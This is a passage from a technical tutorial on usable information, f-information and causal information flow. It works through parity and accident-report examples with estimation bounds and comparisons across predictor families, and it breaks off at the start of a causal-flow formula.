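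This result depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the outcome is the height of a worker's fall, with a variance of 1 square metre, and the input explains half of that variance. The usable information is 0.5 nats when height is measured in metres, but 5,000 nats when it is measured in centimetres. If the input and the height are jointly normal, their mutual information is 0.347 nats in either unit.

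*When Does Text Inform?* (2026), which measures what text adds to time-series forecasts, avoids dependence on the unit of measurement by using R² itself, which is a fraction rather than a number of bits. Another solution is to let the predictors set the variance as well as the mean. Usable information then becomes −½ ln(1 − R²), which does not depend on the unit and equals mutual information when the variables are jointly normal.

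### The parity example in both directions

X is again a number from 0 to 3, and Y is its parity. Without the number, the best logistic regression gives each parity a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 1 bit. With the number, the best slope is about 0.91 and the best intercept about −1.36:

| Number | Probability of "odd" | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.204 | 0.329 bits |
| 1 | 0.388 | 1.364 bits |
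| 2 | 0.612 | 1.364 bits |
| 3 | 0.796 | 0.329 bits |

The average loss is 0.847 bits, so I_V(X→Y) = 1 − 0.847 = 0.153 bits. The regression can only make "odd" steadily more or less likely as the number grows. A positive slope improves the predictions for 0 and 3 but makes those for 1 and 2 worse than a coin toss.

To predict the number from its parity, we can use a softmax, the extension of logistic regression to more than two outcomes. Each number k gets a score aₖ + bₖy, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Since y has only two values, we can set the four scores separately for each parity. If we give the two numbers with the given parity a score of c and the other two a score of 0, the loss is 1 + log₂(1 + e^−c) bits. This is 1.010 bits at c = 5 and approaches 1 bit as c grows. Without the parity, the best loss is 2 bits, so I_V(Y→X) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

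Mutual information is 1 bit in both directions, while usable information is 0.153 bits from number to parity and 1 bit from parity to number. The two directions cannot share a predictor family, because a predictor of parity returns two probabilities and a predictor of number returns four. Both families here use softmax with linear scores, but the parity predictors have two free parameters and the number predictors have six. An analyst who reports a difference between directions should therefore name both families. With lookup tables, which store separate probabilities for every input, usable information is 1 bit in both directions.

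### Creating usable information by computation

We now give the logistic regression a second feature, X mod 2, which is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. The regression can set the weight on X to zero and put a large weight on the new feature. With a weight of 10 and an intercept of −5, the loss is 0.010 bits. Larger weights bring it as close to zero as we like, so usable information rises from 0.153 bits to 1 bit.

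Mutual information cannot rise in this way, because of the data processing inequality. The pair (X, X mod 2) is computed from X alone, so it cannot have more mutual information with the parity than the 1 bit X already had. The new feature removes the calculation the regression would otherwise have to do, because the feature is the parity itself.

Adding a feature raises usable information only if the predictor family can use it. Adding X² leaves usable information at 0.153 bits. Replacing x with 3 − x swaps odd and even, so a curve that bends upwards fits exactly as well as its mirror image that bends downwards, and the best fit is a straight line. Adding both X² and X³ raises usable information to 1 bit, because a cubic curve can change direction often enough to separate 0 and 2 from 1 and 3.

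Computation can also make data less predictable. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) study "time-bounded entropy". It is close to the restricted entropy of a family of programs with limited running time, but they choose the program that minimises length plus loss, rather than loss alone. They prove that a pseudorandom generator, which stretches k random bits into n bits that look random, raises this entropy by almost n − k bits for programs that run in polynomial time. Shannon entropy does not rise, because the k random bits determine the whole output.

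### Where the direction comes from

Mutual information is symmetric because the joint entropy splits in two equivalent ways, H(X) + H(Y|X) and H(Y) + H(X|Y). In the parity example both sums are 2 bits. The restricted entropies give different sums:

- H_V(X|∅) + H_V(Y|X) = 2 + 0.847 = 2.847 bits
- H_V(Y|∅) + H_V(X|Y) = 1 + 1 = 2 bits

The gap of 0.847 bits also equals the difference in usable information between the two directions, 1 − 0.153. The two are always equal, because subtracting I_V(X→Y) from I_V(Y→X) and rearranging the four entropies gives the difference between the two sums.

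The joint probability still factors both ways, p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), but a restricted family may be able to express the factors on one side and not those on the other. Here the softmax predictor can approximate p(x|y) as closely as we like, while no logistic regression on the raw number comes close to p(y|x).

The gap can also occur with more powerful predictors. Xu and colleagues argue that if V contains every function computable in polynomial time and h is a one-way function, then I_V(X→h(X)) is much larger than I_V(h(X)→X).

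Finzi and colleagues prove a related result for one-way permutations, which rearrange the strings of n bits. The two ways of splitting the time-bounded entropy differ by an amount that grows faster than log n. Suppose a predictor sees f(x) and gives the true x a probability of q on average. Sampling from its distribution then recovers x with probability q. Since f is one-way, q must eventually fall below 1/nᶜ for every power c. The logarithm is concave, so the average log loss is at least −log₂ q, which is then more than c log₂ n. In the forward direction, a program can compute f(x) from x, so almost no uncertainty remains.

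This guaranteed gap can be small compared with the total, because one-wayness makes it infeasible to recover the input exactly, but much of the input may still be easy to predict. For example, suppose a function copies the first 900 of 1,000 bits unchanged and applies a one-way permutation to the last 100. Reversing the whole function is as hard as reversing the permutation, but the output still contains 900 bits of the input unchanged. Usable information is then at least 900 bits when predicting the input from the output, and about 1,000 when predicting the output from the input.

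Finzi and colleagues also observed a gap in trained networks. They trained transformers on eight steps of rule 30, a cellular automaton that researchers believe is one-way. The loss reached the Shannon entropy when the model predicted the later state from the earlier one, but stayed above it in reverse. They then trained models on chess games, putting either the moves or the final board first. The total loss was higher with the board first, since working out the moves from a final position is harder than following them to it. With little computing power the difference disappeared, probably because the models had learned only surface statistics that both orders share.

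### Ease of prediction and cause

If I_V(X→Y) is larger than I_V(Y→X), the chosen predictors gain more from X when predicting Y than from Y when predicting X. This does not mean that X causes Y. However, Xu and colleagues point out that several methods for discovering causes use this asymmetry to infer the direction of causation, since effects are often easier to predict from causes than the reverse. The chess games fit this pattern, because the moves produce the final board.

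In the parity example, a number X determines its parity, but under logistic regression and its softmax extension, the parity has more usable information about X than X has about the parity. Adding X mod 2 as a feature removes this difference without changing how the parity is determined. An asymmetry that depends on the choice of features cannot by itself be evidence about causes.

The same caution applies to information inside a model. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from a network's internal values. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that a probe measures whether information is available in those values, not whether the network uses it. For instance, a probe might predict the month of an accident from an accident classifier's internal values even if the month has no effect on the codes.

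### Estimating usable information from samples

To estimate usable information from N samples, replace both averages in the definition by averages over the samples and find the best predictor for each. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate Î_V satisfies

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. B is a limit on the size of every log-probability: log₂ f[x](y) must lie between −B and B for every predictor, input and outcome. R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise:

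R_N = average of sup over f in V of |(1/N) Σ σᵢ log₂ f[xᵢ](yᵢ)|

Each σᵢ is +1 or −1, chosen by a separate toss of a fair coin. We multiply each sample's log-probability by its sign and look for the predictor that makes the total as large as possible. With only one predictor, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and R_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. But a family that can set each sample's probability separately can fit the signs for any number of samples, so R_N does not shrink and the bound is useless.

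For the parity example, allow all logistic regressions that keep both probabilities between 1/8 and 7/8 for every number. The best one, whose probabilities run from 0.204 to 0.796, is among them. No log-probability is below −3, so B is 3 bits. About N/4 samples fall on each number, and their random signs add up to √(N/4) or less on average. Multiplying by the largest log-probability and adding up over the four numbers gives

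R_N ≤ 4 × 3 × √(N/4) / N = 6/√N

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.025 and the other term of the bound is 16.3/√N. The total is 4 × 6/√N + 16.3/√N = 40.3/√N bits. With 10,000 samples the error is at most 0.40 bits, more than twice the true value of 0.153. With a million samples it is at most 0.04 bits.

In practice, estimates are usually much more accurate than the guarantee. The log losses in the parity example are either 0.329 or 1.364 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.518 bits, so the average over 10,000 samples is typically off by about 0.005 bits. Xu and colleagues saw something similar when they used estimates of usable information to reconstruct which variables in artificial data depended on which. In one simulation with 10-dimensional variables, about 100 samples were enough to recover the correct structure.

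The bound shows which families of predictors are safe to use with complicated inputs. The calculation above also covers lookup tables with the same limits on their probabilities, and for K equally common inputs it gives R_N ≤ B√(K/N). If no two accident reports are the same, K is at least as large as N, so this bound stays at or above B however many reports are collected, and a lookup table would memorise them. For linear predictors with weights of limited size, by contrast, Xu and colleagues derive a bound that depends on the lengths of the input and output vectors but has no separate term for the number of dimensions. Being able to restrict the predictors in this way is the main practical advantage of usable information over mutual information, which allows no such restriction.

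The limit B is necessary because one confident mistake can otherwise make the loss arbitrarily large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors learned from a finite number of sequences. Such a predictor may give zero probability to a possible event that was absent from its training data, which makes its expected divergence from the true distribution infinite at any sample size. Keeping probabilities away from zero prevents this but also changes the family of predictors. If a lookup table cannot give either parity a probability above 7/8, the usable information in the parity example falls from 1 bit to 0.807 bits.

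### How much depends on the family

The most common objection to usable information is that an analyst can change the result by choosing another family. In the parity example, the same number has anywhere from 0 to 1 bit of usable information about the same label:

| Predictive family | I_V(X→Y) |
|---|---|
| Constant predictions only | 0 bits |
| Logistic regression on X | 0.153 bits |
| Logistic regression on X and X² | 0.153 bits |
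| One cut-off, with a probability on each side | 0.311 bits |
| Logistic regression on X, X² and X³ | 1 bit |
| Lookup table | 1 bit |

Some methods for fair machine learning transform people's records so that a classifier cannot recover a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. In their 2020 paper, Xu and colleagues trained such transformations against one family of neural networks and then tested whether other families could recover the attribute. On three datasets, the transformations generally hid the attribute from the networks they were trained against but failed to hide it from different ones. Low usable information for one family therefore does not show that the information is gone.

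The objection is serious if the question is about the input alone. But if the question is what a certain kind of model can get from the input, the answer should depend on the kind of model. For example, a hospital choosing between two scanners for a particular diagnostic program needs to know what that program can extract from each scanner's output, not what an unlimited predictor could.

The family must then match the predictor the analyst cares about, including any fixed processing before it, and every reported value should name both the family and that processing. In *When Does Text Inform?*, for example, a linear model works on an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computed from the text. The result describes what a linear model can use from that embedding, and a different embedding of the same text could give a different value.

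According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), the key strength of usable information is that it puts many comparisons on a common scale of bits. The comparison is straightforward when the predictor family and the label stay the same, as when an analyst compares two versions of an accident report for one type of classifier. If the family changes too, a difference of 0.2 bits may come from the reports, the classifiers or both.

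### When it exceeds mutual information

Usable information can be smaller or larger than mutual information, because limiting the predictors can worsen the prediction made without the input as well as the one made with it. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2023) states that usable information is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it as less than mutual information when the family of predictors is limited, which is not true in general.

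In the earlier example of accident reports, the sentence about falling has 0.311 bits of mutual information with the label. Half of the reports contain the sentence, and all of those accidents are falls, as are half of the others. Consider a predictor that can only assign a fall a probability of 1 or 0.5. Without the input, it must always assign 0.5, because a single accident of another kind would make its loss infinite if it assigned 1. Its loss is therefore 1 bit, although the entropy is only 0.811 bits. With the input, it can assign 1 when the sentence is present and 0.5 otherwise, which reduces its loss to 0.5 bits, the lowest that any predictor could reach with that input. The usable information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits, which is more than the mutual information.

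*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) defines a quantity that makes the general rule clear. The V-entropy gap G_V is the restricted entropy minus the true entropy, and it is never negative. Writing each restricted entropy as the true entropy plus its gap gives

I_V(X→Y) = I(X;Y) + G_V(Y|∅) − G_V(Y|X)

Usable information exceeds mutual information whenever the family's limits increase its prediction loss more without the input than with it. In the example, the gap is 0.189 bits without the input and 0 with it, so usable information is 0.311 + 0.189 = 0.5 bits. If the family can express the true label frequencies, G_V(Y|∅) is zero and usable information cannot exceed mutual information. Logistic regression with an intercept and most neural classifiers meet this condition. The Gaussian predictors with a fixed variance do not, which is why their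 usable information about the height of a fall could reach 5,000 nats.

Some researchers avoid the problem by starting from the true entropy H(Y) instead of H_V(Y|∅), as in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020). The result can then never exceed mutual information, but it can be negative. For the predictor that can only output "certainly a fall" or "fifty-fifty", an uninformative input would score 0.811 − 1 = −0.189 bits. The two definitions agree whenever the family can express the label frequencies.

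### When training misses the best predictor

The definition and the sampling bound both assume that we can find the best predictor in the family. This is realistic for logistic regression, because its loss has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. Training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find the best predictor.

Imperfect training can make the estimate too low or too high. If training with the input stops too early, the estimate is too low. In the parity example, a logistic regression that stopped at a slope of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.875 bits, and the estimate would be 0.125 bits instead of 0.153. If training without the input doesn't reach the lowest possible loss, the estimate is too high. This error is usually easier to avoid, since the predictor only has to learn the label frequencies.

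*From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) separates three reasons why a system predicts badly: its input lacks information, its predictor family cannot use the information, or its training has not found a good predictor. Each has a different remedy. In the parity example, the total loss is 0.875 bits, of which 0.847 bits come from the limits of logistic regression, 0.028 bits from poor training and none from missing information. More training would therefore help very little, but a better feature could remove almost all of the loss.

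When a large neural network predicts poorly, an analyst usually cannot tell whether the predictor family is too limited or the training fell short, because nobody knows the lowest loss the network could reach. One solution is to restrict the family to predictors that a given optimisation method can reach with a given architecture, an option Finzi and colleagues mention for their own measure. The measured value then describes the whole training procedure, so changing the learning rate may change it.

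Overfitting causes errors as well. In Xu and colleagues' test on videos of moving digits, the values became irregular for frames further apart, which they attributed to overfitting. Neural estimators of mutual information can also overfit. In tests by Abdelaleem and colleagues, estimates on held-out data rose at first, then collapsed as training continued.

Even a perfect search gives the usable information for a family of predictors, not for a particular deployed model. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that each have 1 bit of usable information relative to the same family. One never misclassifies an input, and the other is wrong half the time.

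### Comparing representations

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses usable information to compare how different neural networks represent their inputs. It scores the similarity of two layers by how well a simple mapping can reconstruct the values in one from the values in the other. With Gaussian predictors, this score amounts to the share of variance explained, as in the linear case above. Reconstruction may be easy in one direction and hard in the other, so the paper uses the lower of the two scores.

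The experiment covered 58 trained image classifiers with 14 architectures and included 12,459 comparisons between layers. Each comparison used three families of mappings, each containing the one before: rotations and reflections, the same with rescaling, and all linear mappings with a constant added. Similarity increased with the size of the family in every comparison. Two layers that looked very different under the first family could look nearly identical under the third.

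This helps to explain what older similarity scores measure. Almudévar and Ortega compared three of them with their own score for rotations with rescaling, using simple fully connected networks. Their score agreed closely with centred kernel alignment (R² = 0.937) and representational similarity analysis (R² = 0.912), both of which compare the distances or similarities between examples within each layer. It agreed less with SVCCA (R² = 0.650), which keeps only the strongest directions of variation in each layer and so discards information that the mapping can use. The older scores are defined without reference to a predictive family, but a researcher who uses one of the first two is in effect choosing rotations with rescaling. The experiments covered only image classifiers and always compared networks of the same general type, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

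Another experiment tested "stitching", in which a trained mapping feeds one network's internal values into the later layers of another. Stitching often worked in one direction and failed in the other, because one layer had discarded information that the other still held.

Usable information in a network's layers is easier to interpret with reference points. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a floor, which is what a chosen set of simpler information already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what could be predicted from the full input. A probe that explains 60% of the variance extracts much more than the simpler information provides if the floor is 10% and the ceiling 65%, but only slightly more if the floor is 58%.

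### Judging image quality

Medical imaging is a natural use for the measure, because people process scans to make them easier to read. In *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) started from 11,130 slices of brain scans and added artificial spots that resembled lesions. They degraded the images to imitate a cheap, low-field scanner and trained a network to restore them. Other neural networks of five sizes then had to detect the spots.

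In one single-spot detection setting, restoration increased usable information for the smaller networks, with fewer than four modules, but the larger ones did better with the degraded originals. Restoration cannot increase mutual information, so that measure could not have shown the benefit to the small networks. The results for the large networks fit the data processing inequality, because restoration removed, along with the noise, some faint traces of the spots that a strong enough detector could have used. Whether restoration helps therefore depends on the person or model that will read the image.

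Lu and colleagues also compared usable information with standard measures of performance. For detecting a single spot, it rose almost linearly with the AUC (R² about 0.99), which is the probability that a random image with a spot gets a higher score than a random image without one. It was less closely related to accuracy, the share of correct answers, in a three-class task (R² about 0.87). Between two stages in the training of one model, accuracy rose only from 96% to 97%, while usable information rose from 0.81 to 0.91. The model had become more confident in answers that were mostly right already, which improves log loss without changing accuracy.

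Lu and colleagues report that they computed usable information on the training images but AUC and accuracy on separate test images, which weakens the comparison between network sizes. Larger networks can memorise more of their training data, so overfitting may explain some of the rise in usable information that continued after the other measures levelled off. They also used the true label entropy as the baseline, which makes no difference here because their networks can express any label frequencies.

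## Two measures called f-information

Researchers use the name f-information for two different quantities. The first replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the definition of mutual information with another divergence. Like mutual information, it is symmetric and assumes a predictor without limits. Williamson and Cranko (2024) write the second with a capital F in *Information Processing Equalities and the Information–Risk Bridge*. It depends on a loss function and on the predictors that an analyst allows, and is closely related to usable information.

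### The divergence type

Let f be a convex function of positive numbers with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is

D_f(p‖q) = Σ q(z) f(p(z)/q(z))

The function f(t) = t log₂ t gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Divergence-type f-information compares the joint distribution of X and Y with the product of their marginals, as mutual information does:

I_f(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y) f( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

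In the parity example there are eight pairs of a number and a parity, and each has a probability of 1/8 under the product of the marginals. The four pairs that match have a joint probability of 1/4, so their ratio is 2. The other four never occur, so their ratio is 0. For any f, the f-information is therefore ½f(2) + ½f(0):

| Measure | f(t) | f(2) | f(0) | I_f(X;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | t log₂ t | 2 | 0 | 1 bit |
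| Chi-squared information | (t − 1)² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total-variation information | abs(t − 1)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared Hellinger information | (√t − 1)² | 0.172 | 1 | 0.586 |

Only mutual information is in bits. For a label with two values, chi-squared information is the share of the label's variance that an unlimited predictor can explain from the input. In the parity example, the number explains all of it. If the two labels are equally common, total-variation information is how much seeing the input lowers such a predictor's error rate. Seeing the number lowers the error rate for parity from 1/2 to 0, so the total-variation information is 1/2.

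Diaz, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Robustness of Information-Theoretic Privacy Measures and Mechanisms*, use such measures to quantify what published data reveal about private facts. They cite a result that limits reconstruction when chi-squared information is below 1. The mean squared error in estimating any function of the private variable, as a share of that function's variance, is then at least 1 minus the chi-squared information. In the accident reports, the sentence about falling and the accident code have a chi-squared information of 1/3, so at least two thirds of any such function's variance remains unexplained.

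Swapping X and Y changes none of these values. An f-divergence usually changes when p and q are swapped, but swapping X and Y leaves the joint distribution and the product of the marginals in the same positions and only reorders the terms of the sum.

In the accident reports, the sentence and the code have a total-variation information of 0.25 in both directions, but they are not equally useful for guessing each other. Knowing whether the sentence is present does not raise the share of correct guesses about the code. Always answering "fall" is right 75% of the time, and checking for the sentence cannot improve on that, because the reports without it are half falls and half other accidents. In the other direction, knowing the code raises the share of correct guesses about whether the sentence is present from 50% to 75%.

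Changing f does not limit the predictor either. Xu and Zheng (2025), in *Separable Computation of Information Measures*, prove that f-information stays the same when we replace X with a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything X reveals about Y. The number's parity is such a summary, so the raw number and its parity have the same divergence-type f-information about the parity. A logistic regression, however, gains 0.153 bits from the raw number and 1 bit from its parity.

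The problem with deterministic classifiers also remains. Their f-information between input and output depends only on how often they give each answer. Chi-squared information doesn't depend even on those frequencies, and equals the number of different answers minus one. A classifier that answers "even" for 0 and "odd" for every other input scores 1, the same as a classifier that is always correct.

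### What it keeps and what it loses

Divergence-type f-information obeys the data processing inequality. If T is computed from X, the ratio for a pair (t, y) is the average of the ratios for the pairs (x, y), weighted by p(x|t). Since f is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values, so I_f(T;Y) cannot exceed I_f(X;Y). If T is the answer to "is the number 0?", chi-squared information falls from 1 to 1/3 and total-variation information from 0.5 to 0.25.

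*Water from Two Rocks* (2018) applies this property to peer prediction, where an organiser pays people for reports that nobody can verify. It explains that if the f-information between one person's reports and another's determines the payment, nobody gains by holding information back.

f-information is also easier to estimate for some choices of f. For variables with finitely many values, Diaz and colleagues show that estimating it from observed frequencies gives an error of at most a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of samples. Their proof requires the slope of f to stay bounded on every finite range. This is true of the chi-squared and total-variation functions but not of t log t, which becomes infinitely steep at zero. The comparable bound they cite for mutual information has an extra factor of log n.

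The chain rule is the main loss. It allows us to add up mutual information in steps: what one observation reveals about Y, plus what another reveals once we know the first. *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure* (2020) notes that f-information does not generally satisfy it. To check this in the parity example, first learn whether the number is 0, and then learn the number itself:

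| Measure | Whole number | "Is it 0?" | Number, given that answer | Sum of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 | 0.311 | 0.689 | 1 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.333 | 0.750 | 1.083 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.583 |

Only the steps of mutual information add up to the total.

f-information can also break a weaker rule that mutual information obeys. If two observations are independent given the quantity they describe, their joint mutual information with that quantity is at most the sum of their separate values. Chi-squared information breaks this rule when the quantity is the number from 0 to 3 and the observations are its two binary digits. Each digit has a chi-squared information of 1 with the number, but together they have 3. A textbook by Polyanskiy and Wu gave two functions f that satisfy the rule, t log t and (t − 1) log t, and left open whether there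 were more. *On the Subadditivity of Mutual f-Information* (Abin and Gohari, 2026) proves that there are, including t log t + ⅔(√t − 1)².

One version of the divergence type does have a direction. Masiha, Gohari and Yassaee (2022), in *f-divergences and their applications in lossy compression and bounding generalization error*, list an alternative definition that compares the joint distribution with p(x)q(y), where q is the distribution that minimises the divergence. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best q is p(y), so the result is mutual information. With the chi-squared function, the value for the accident reports is 0.309 from sentence to code and 0.333 from code to sentence. This asymmetry comes from optimising only one marginal. The calculation still uses the true joint probabilities, so it does not reflect what a limited predictor could learn.

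### From a loss to a measure of information

The model-class type is based on prediction. *Le Cam meets LeCun* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2014) gives the version without limits on the predictor. It uses "f-information" for a quantity that compares several distributions, in this case the distributions of inputs for each label. It shows that, for any loss function and any label frequencies, seeing the input reduces the lowest achievable average loss by an amount equal to an f-information, for a suitable f.

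Williamson and Cranko extend the link to restricted predictors. They use the statistical term "risk" for average loss. The construction has four steps:

1. For each label i, take its frequency πᵢ and the distribution Eᵢ of the inputs that come with it.
2. For each allowed predictor h, turn its loss ℓ into a score, fᵢ(x) = −πᵢ ℓ(h(x), i).
3. Average each fᵢ over the inputs that come with label i, and add up the results. The total is minus the predictor's average loss.
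4. Find the largest total that any allowed predictor can reach.

If F is the set of all the scores from the second step, the result is

I_F(E) = sup over f in F of Σᵢ (average of fᵢ(x) over Eᵢ) = −(lowest average loss)

The supremum, written sup, is the smallest number that no total exceeds. The data fix the frequencies and the inputs, so an analyst chooses a measure of information by choosing a loss and, if the predictors are restricted, a model class.

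The choice of predictor and the choice of loss are separate. In the parity example, an unlimited predictor lowers the log loss by 1 bit and logistic regression lowers it by 0.153 bits, or 15% as much. If the loss is instead the share of wrong answers, an unlimited predictor lowers it by 0.5 and logistic regression by 0.25, or half as much. The regression can predict "even" for 0 and "odd" for the rest, and this loss adds no penalty for overconfidence about the number 2.

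We can also start from a measure and find a matching loss. The total-variation information of 0.25 in the accident reports is the reduction in average loss if a wrong answer has a loss of 0.5 when the accident was a fall and 1.5 when it was not. If we ignore the sentence, the lowest average loss is 0.375, whether we always answer "fall" or always answer "other". If we use it, we answer "fall" when the sentence is present and "other" when it is missing, and the average loss is 0.125. An analyst who reports 0.25 has in effect accepted these losses, even if missing a fall is the more serious mistake.

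Williamson and Cranko conclude that, for prediction and learning, the amount of information in data depends on how people will use it. They credit the statistician Morris DeGroot, who argued in 1962 that people eventually act on information and that the value of an act depends on its consequences. Their conclusion leaves intact the case for mutual information in communication, where entropy is provably the right measure. But using mutual information elsewhere means choosing log loss and unlimited predictors, and that choice needs its own justification.

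### Data processing as an equality

The data processing inequality compares two inputs by the same measure. Williamson and Cranko instead derive an equality with a different measure on each side. Let S be a process that changes the input, such as adding noise, and let ES be the inputs after this change. Then

I_F(ES) = I_SF(E)

where SF contains every score in F after averaging over what S might do to the input. The proof consists of taking the averages in a different order.

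Suppose that half of the time, at random, someone replaces the number in the parity example with a fresh draw from 0 to 3. The best lookup table now gives a probability of 0.75 to the parity of the number it receives, and the gain falls from 1 bit to 0.189 bits. The other side of the equality keeps the original numbers and changes the scores. Each new score is half the old score for that number plus half the average over all four numbers. The highest total is then −0.811 bits, which is a loss of 0.811 bits. The loss without the number is 1 bit, so the gain is again 0.189 bits.

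The averaging applies to the scores, not the predictors. If we convert the averaged scores in this example back into probabilities, the two parities get 0.570 and 0.329. These add up to only 0.90, so no predictor has exactly these scores.

Similarly, training on randomly flipped labels is equivalent to training on correct labels with a different loss. Researchers already use this equivalence to correct for label noise.

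The equality helps to explain why processing can create usable information. If F contains the scores of every possible predictor, no averaged score can beat the best of them, which gives the familiar inequality. If F is restricted, the averaged scores may be better than any in F. For example, let S replace each number by its parity. SF then contains the scores of rules that compute the parity and then apply a logistic regression, and the best of these scores is better than that of any logistic regression on the raw number.

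Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, shows that the inequality still holds under restrictions on decision rules if putting noise in front of an allowed rule always produces another allowed rule. Fairness requirements meet this condition when they concern only how the final decisions relate to the truth. Logistic regression on the raw number does not meet it, because computing the parity first produces a rule that is not allowed. Van Rooyen leaves computational limits to future work.

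The same paper shows how much restricting the decision rules can change a comparison between two signals. In its example, the first signal reports a yes-or-no label with the same error rate for two groups of people. The second makes no errors for one group and has twice that error rate for the other group. With the loss and label frequencies in the example, an unrestricted decision-maker does equally well with either signal. Equalised odds requires equal error rates in both groups, so a decision-maker who must satisfy it has to ignore the second signal.

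### Where usable information fits

To get usable information from F-information, choose log loss and let F be the scores of the predictors in the predictive family V. I_F(E) is then −H_V(Y|X), and

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) + I_F(E)

For logistic regression in the parity example, this is 1 − 0.847 = 0.153 bits. Without the first term, F-information is −0.847 and does not measure a fall in loss. Williamson and Cranko deal with this by shifting the loss so that the best constant prediction has an average loss of zero. They also consider classes that contain all the constant scores, for which F-information cannot be negative once the loss is shifted. Optional ignorance prevents negative values of usable information in the same way.

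Their theory covers only labels with finitely many values, while the definition by Xu and colleagues also allows continuous outcomes, such as the height of a fall.

Williamson and Cranko take F to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its scores. This assumption does not change the value, since an average of several totals cannot exceed the largest of them. Averaging the predictors themselves can change the value under log loss, contrary to what Williamson and Cranko say.

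The parity example provides a counterexample, using three very steep logistic regressions. The first predicts "odd" for 1, 2 and 3, the second for 0 and 1, and the third only for 3. The average of their probabilities is close to 2/3 for the true parity of every number. The log loss of this average is therefore about 0.585 bits, a gain of 0.415 bits, while no single logistic regression gains more than 0.153 bits. Usable information does not require a convex family, and making the family convex can change the amount of usable information.

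Williamson and Cranko also define an "F-mutual information", which is easy to confuse with usable information. It measures how well the allowed functions can distinguish true pairs (x, y) from mismatched ones. If all functions are allowed, it equals the divergence type of f-information.

With restricted functions, the measure can differ from usable information even when both use logistic regression. Suppose a logistic regression takes a number and a parity as separate features and is trained to distinguish true pairs from equally many mismatched ones. Both groups have the same average number and the same average parity, so the best it can do is assign every pair a probability of 0.5. It gains 0 bits, while a logistic regression that predicts the parity from the number gains 0.153 bits.

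### Reading a reported value

The notation does not settle which measure a paper uses. Williamson and Cranko write F for the set of scores, H for the set of predictors, and φ for the convex function that others call f. Xu and colleagues write V for the predictive family and f for a single predictor. Before interpreting a value of "f-information", a reader should check the following:

- Is f a convex function with f(1) = 0, or is F a class of functions? A convex function alone places no limit on the predictor.
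- What is the exact formula for f? *Water from Two Rocks* leaves out the factor of ½ in total variation, which doubles the value for the parity example from 0.5 to 1.
- Does the divergence use the actual product of the marginals, or does it minimise over one of them? Only the minimised version can depend on direction.
- If predictors are restricted, what are the loss, the predictors and any fixed processing of the input?
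- Has the paper subtracted the loss without the input? If not, a value of −0.847 and a gain of 0.153 bits may describe the same predictor.
- Does the measure compare the inputs that come with different labels, or true pairs with mismatched ones?

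## Causal information flow: setting an input instead of observing it

Causal information flow measures how much setting one variable from outside affects another. The measures discussed so far use only observed values, so they can be high for any input that varies with the output, even if changing that input has no effect on the output.

### Observing and setting

Suppose an accident classifier predicts a fall only when a report mentions ice, and ignores everything else. Half of the reports have winter dates and half have summer dates. Ice appears in 80% of the winter reports and 20% of the summer ones, so the classifier predicts a fall for 80% of the reports with winter dates. If we change the date on every report to a winter one and leave the text alone, it predicts a fall for 50% of all reports, the same share as before the change.

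The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference, in which p(ŷ|x) is the probability of output ŷ after observing x, and p(ŷ|do(x)) is its probability after setting x. In this example, p(fall|winter) is 0.8 and p(fall|do(winter)) is 0.5. The date has 0.278 bits of mutual information with the output, although changing the date never changes the output.

To calculate the effect of setting a variable, we need a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The joint probability is then a product with one factor per variable. In the example, the season influences both the date and the mention of ice, and only the ice influences the output:

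p(season, date, ice, ŷ) = p(season) p(date|season) p(ice|season) p(ŷ|ice)

Setting the date removes the factor p(date|season) and leaves the others unchanged. Observing the date keeps that factor, so a winter date makes winter more likely, which makes ice more likely. Ay and Polani note that the probabilities after setting a variable exist even for values that never occur, because they depend on how the system works rather than on the observed cases.

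Observational records are sometimes enough. Lizier and Prokopenko describe Pearl's back-door adjustment, which averages over a variable that blocks every indirect connection:

p(ŷ|do(date)) = Σ p(ŷ|date, ice) p(ice)

For a winter date, the probability of "fall" is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. The adjustment works only if the records contain all the relevant combinations, including winter reports without ice. An analyst with access to the model does not need the records to contain them, because the analyst can edit the input and run the model again. Deleting text from a language model's context is one such intervention.

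### Ay and Polani's formula

The causal information flow from A to B is

I(A→B) = Σ p(a) Σ p(b|do(a)) log₂ [ p(b|do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(b|do(a′)) ]

where the outer sums run over a and b, and the sum in the denominator runs over a′. The denominator is the distribution that B would have if someone set A at random, using each value as often as it normally occurs. The flow is therefore the mutual information between A and B in a randomised experiment. It is an average of Kullback-Leibler divergences, so it is never negative.

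We can also hold a set of other variables S fixed:

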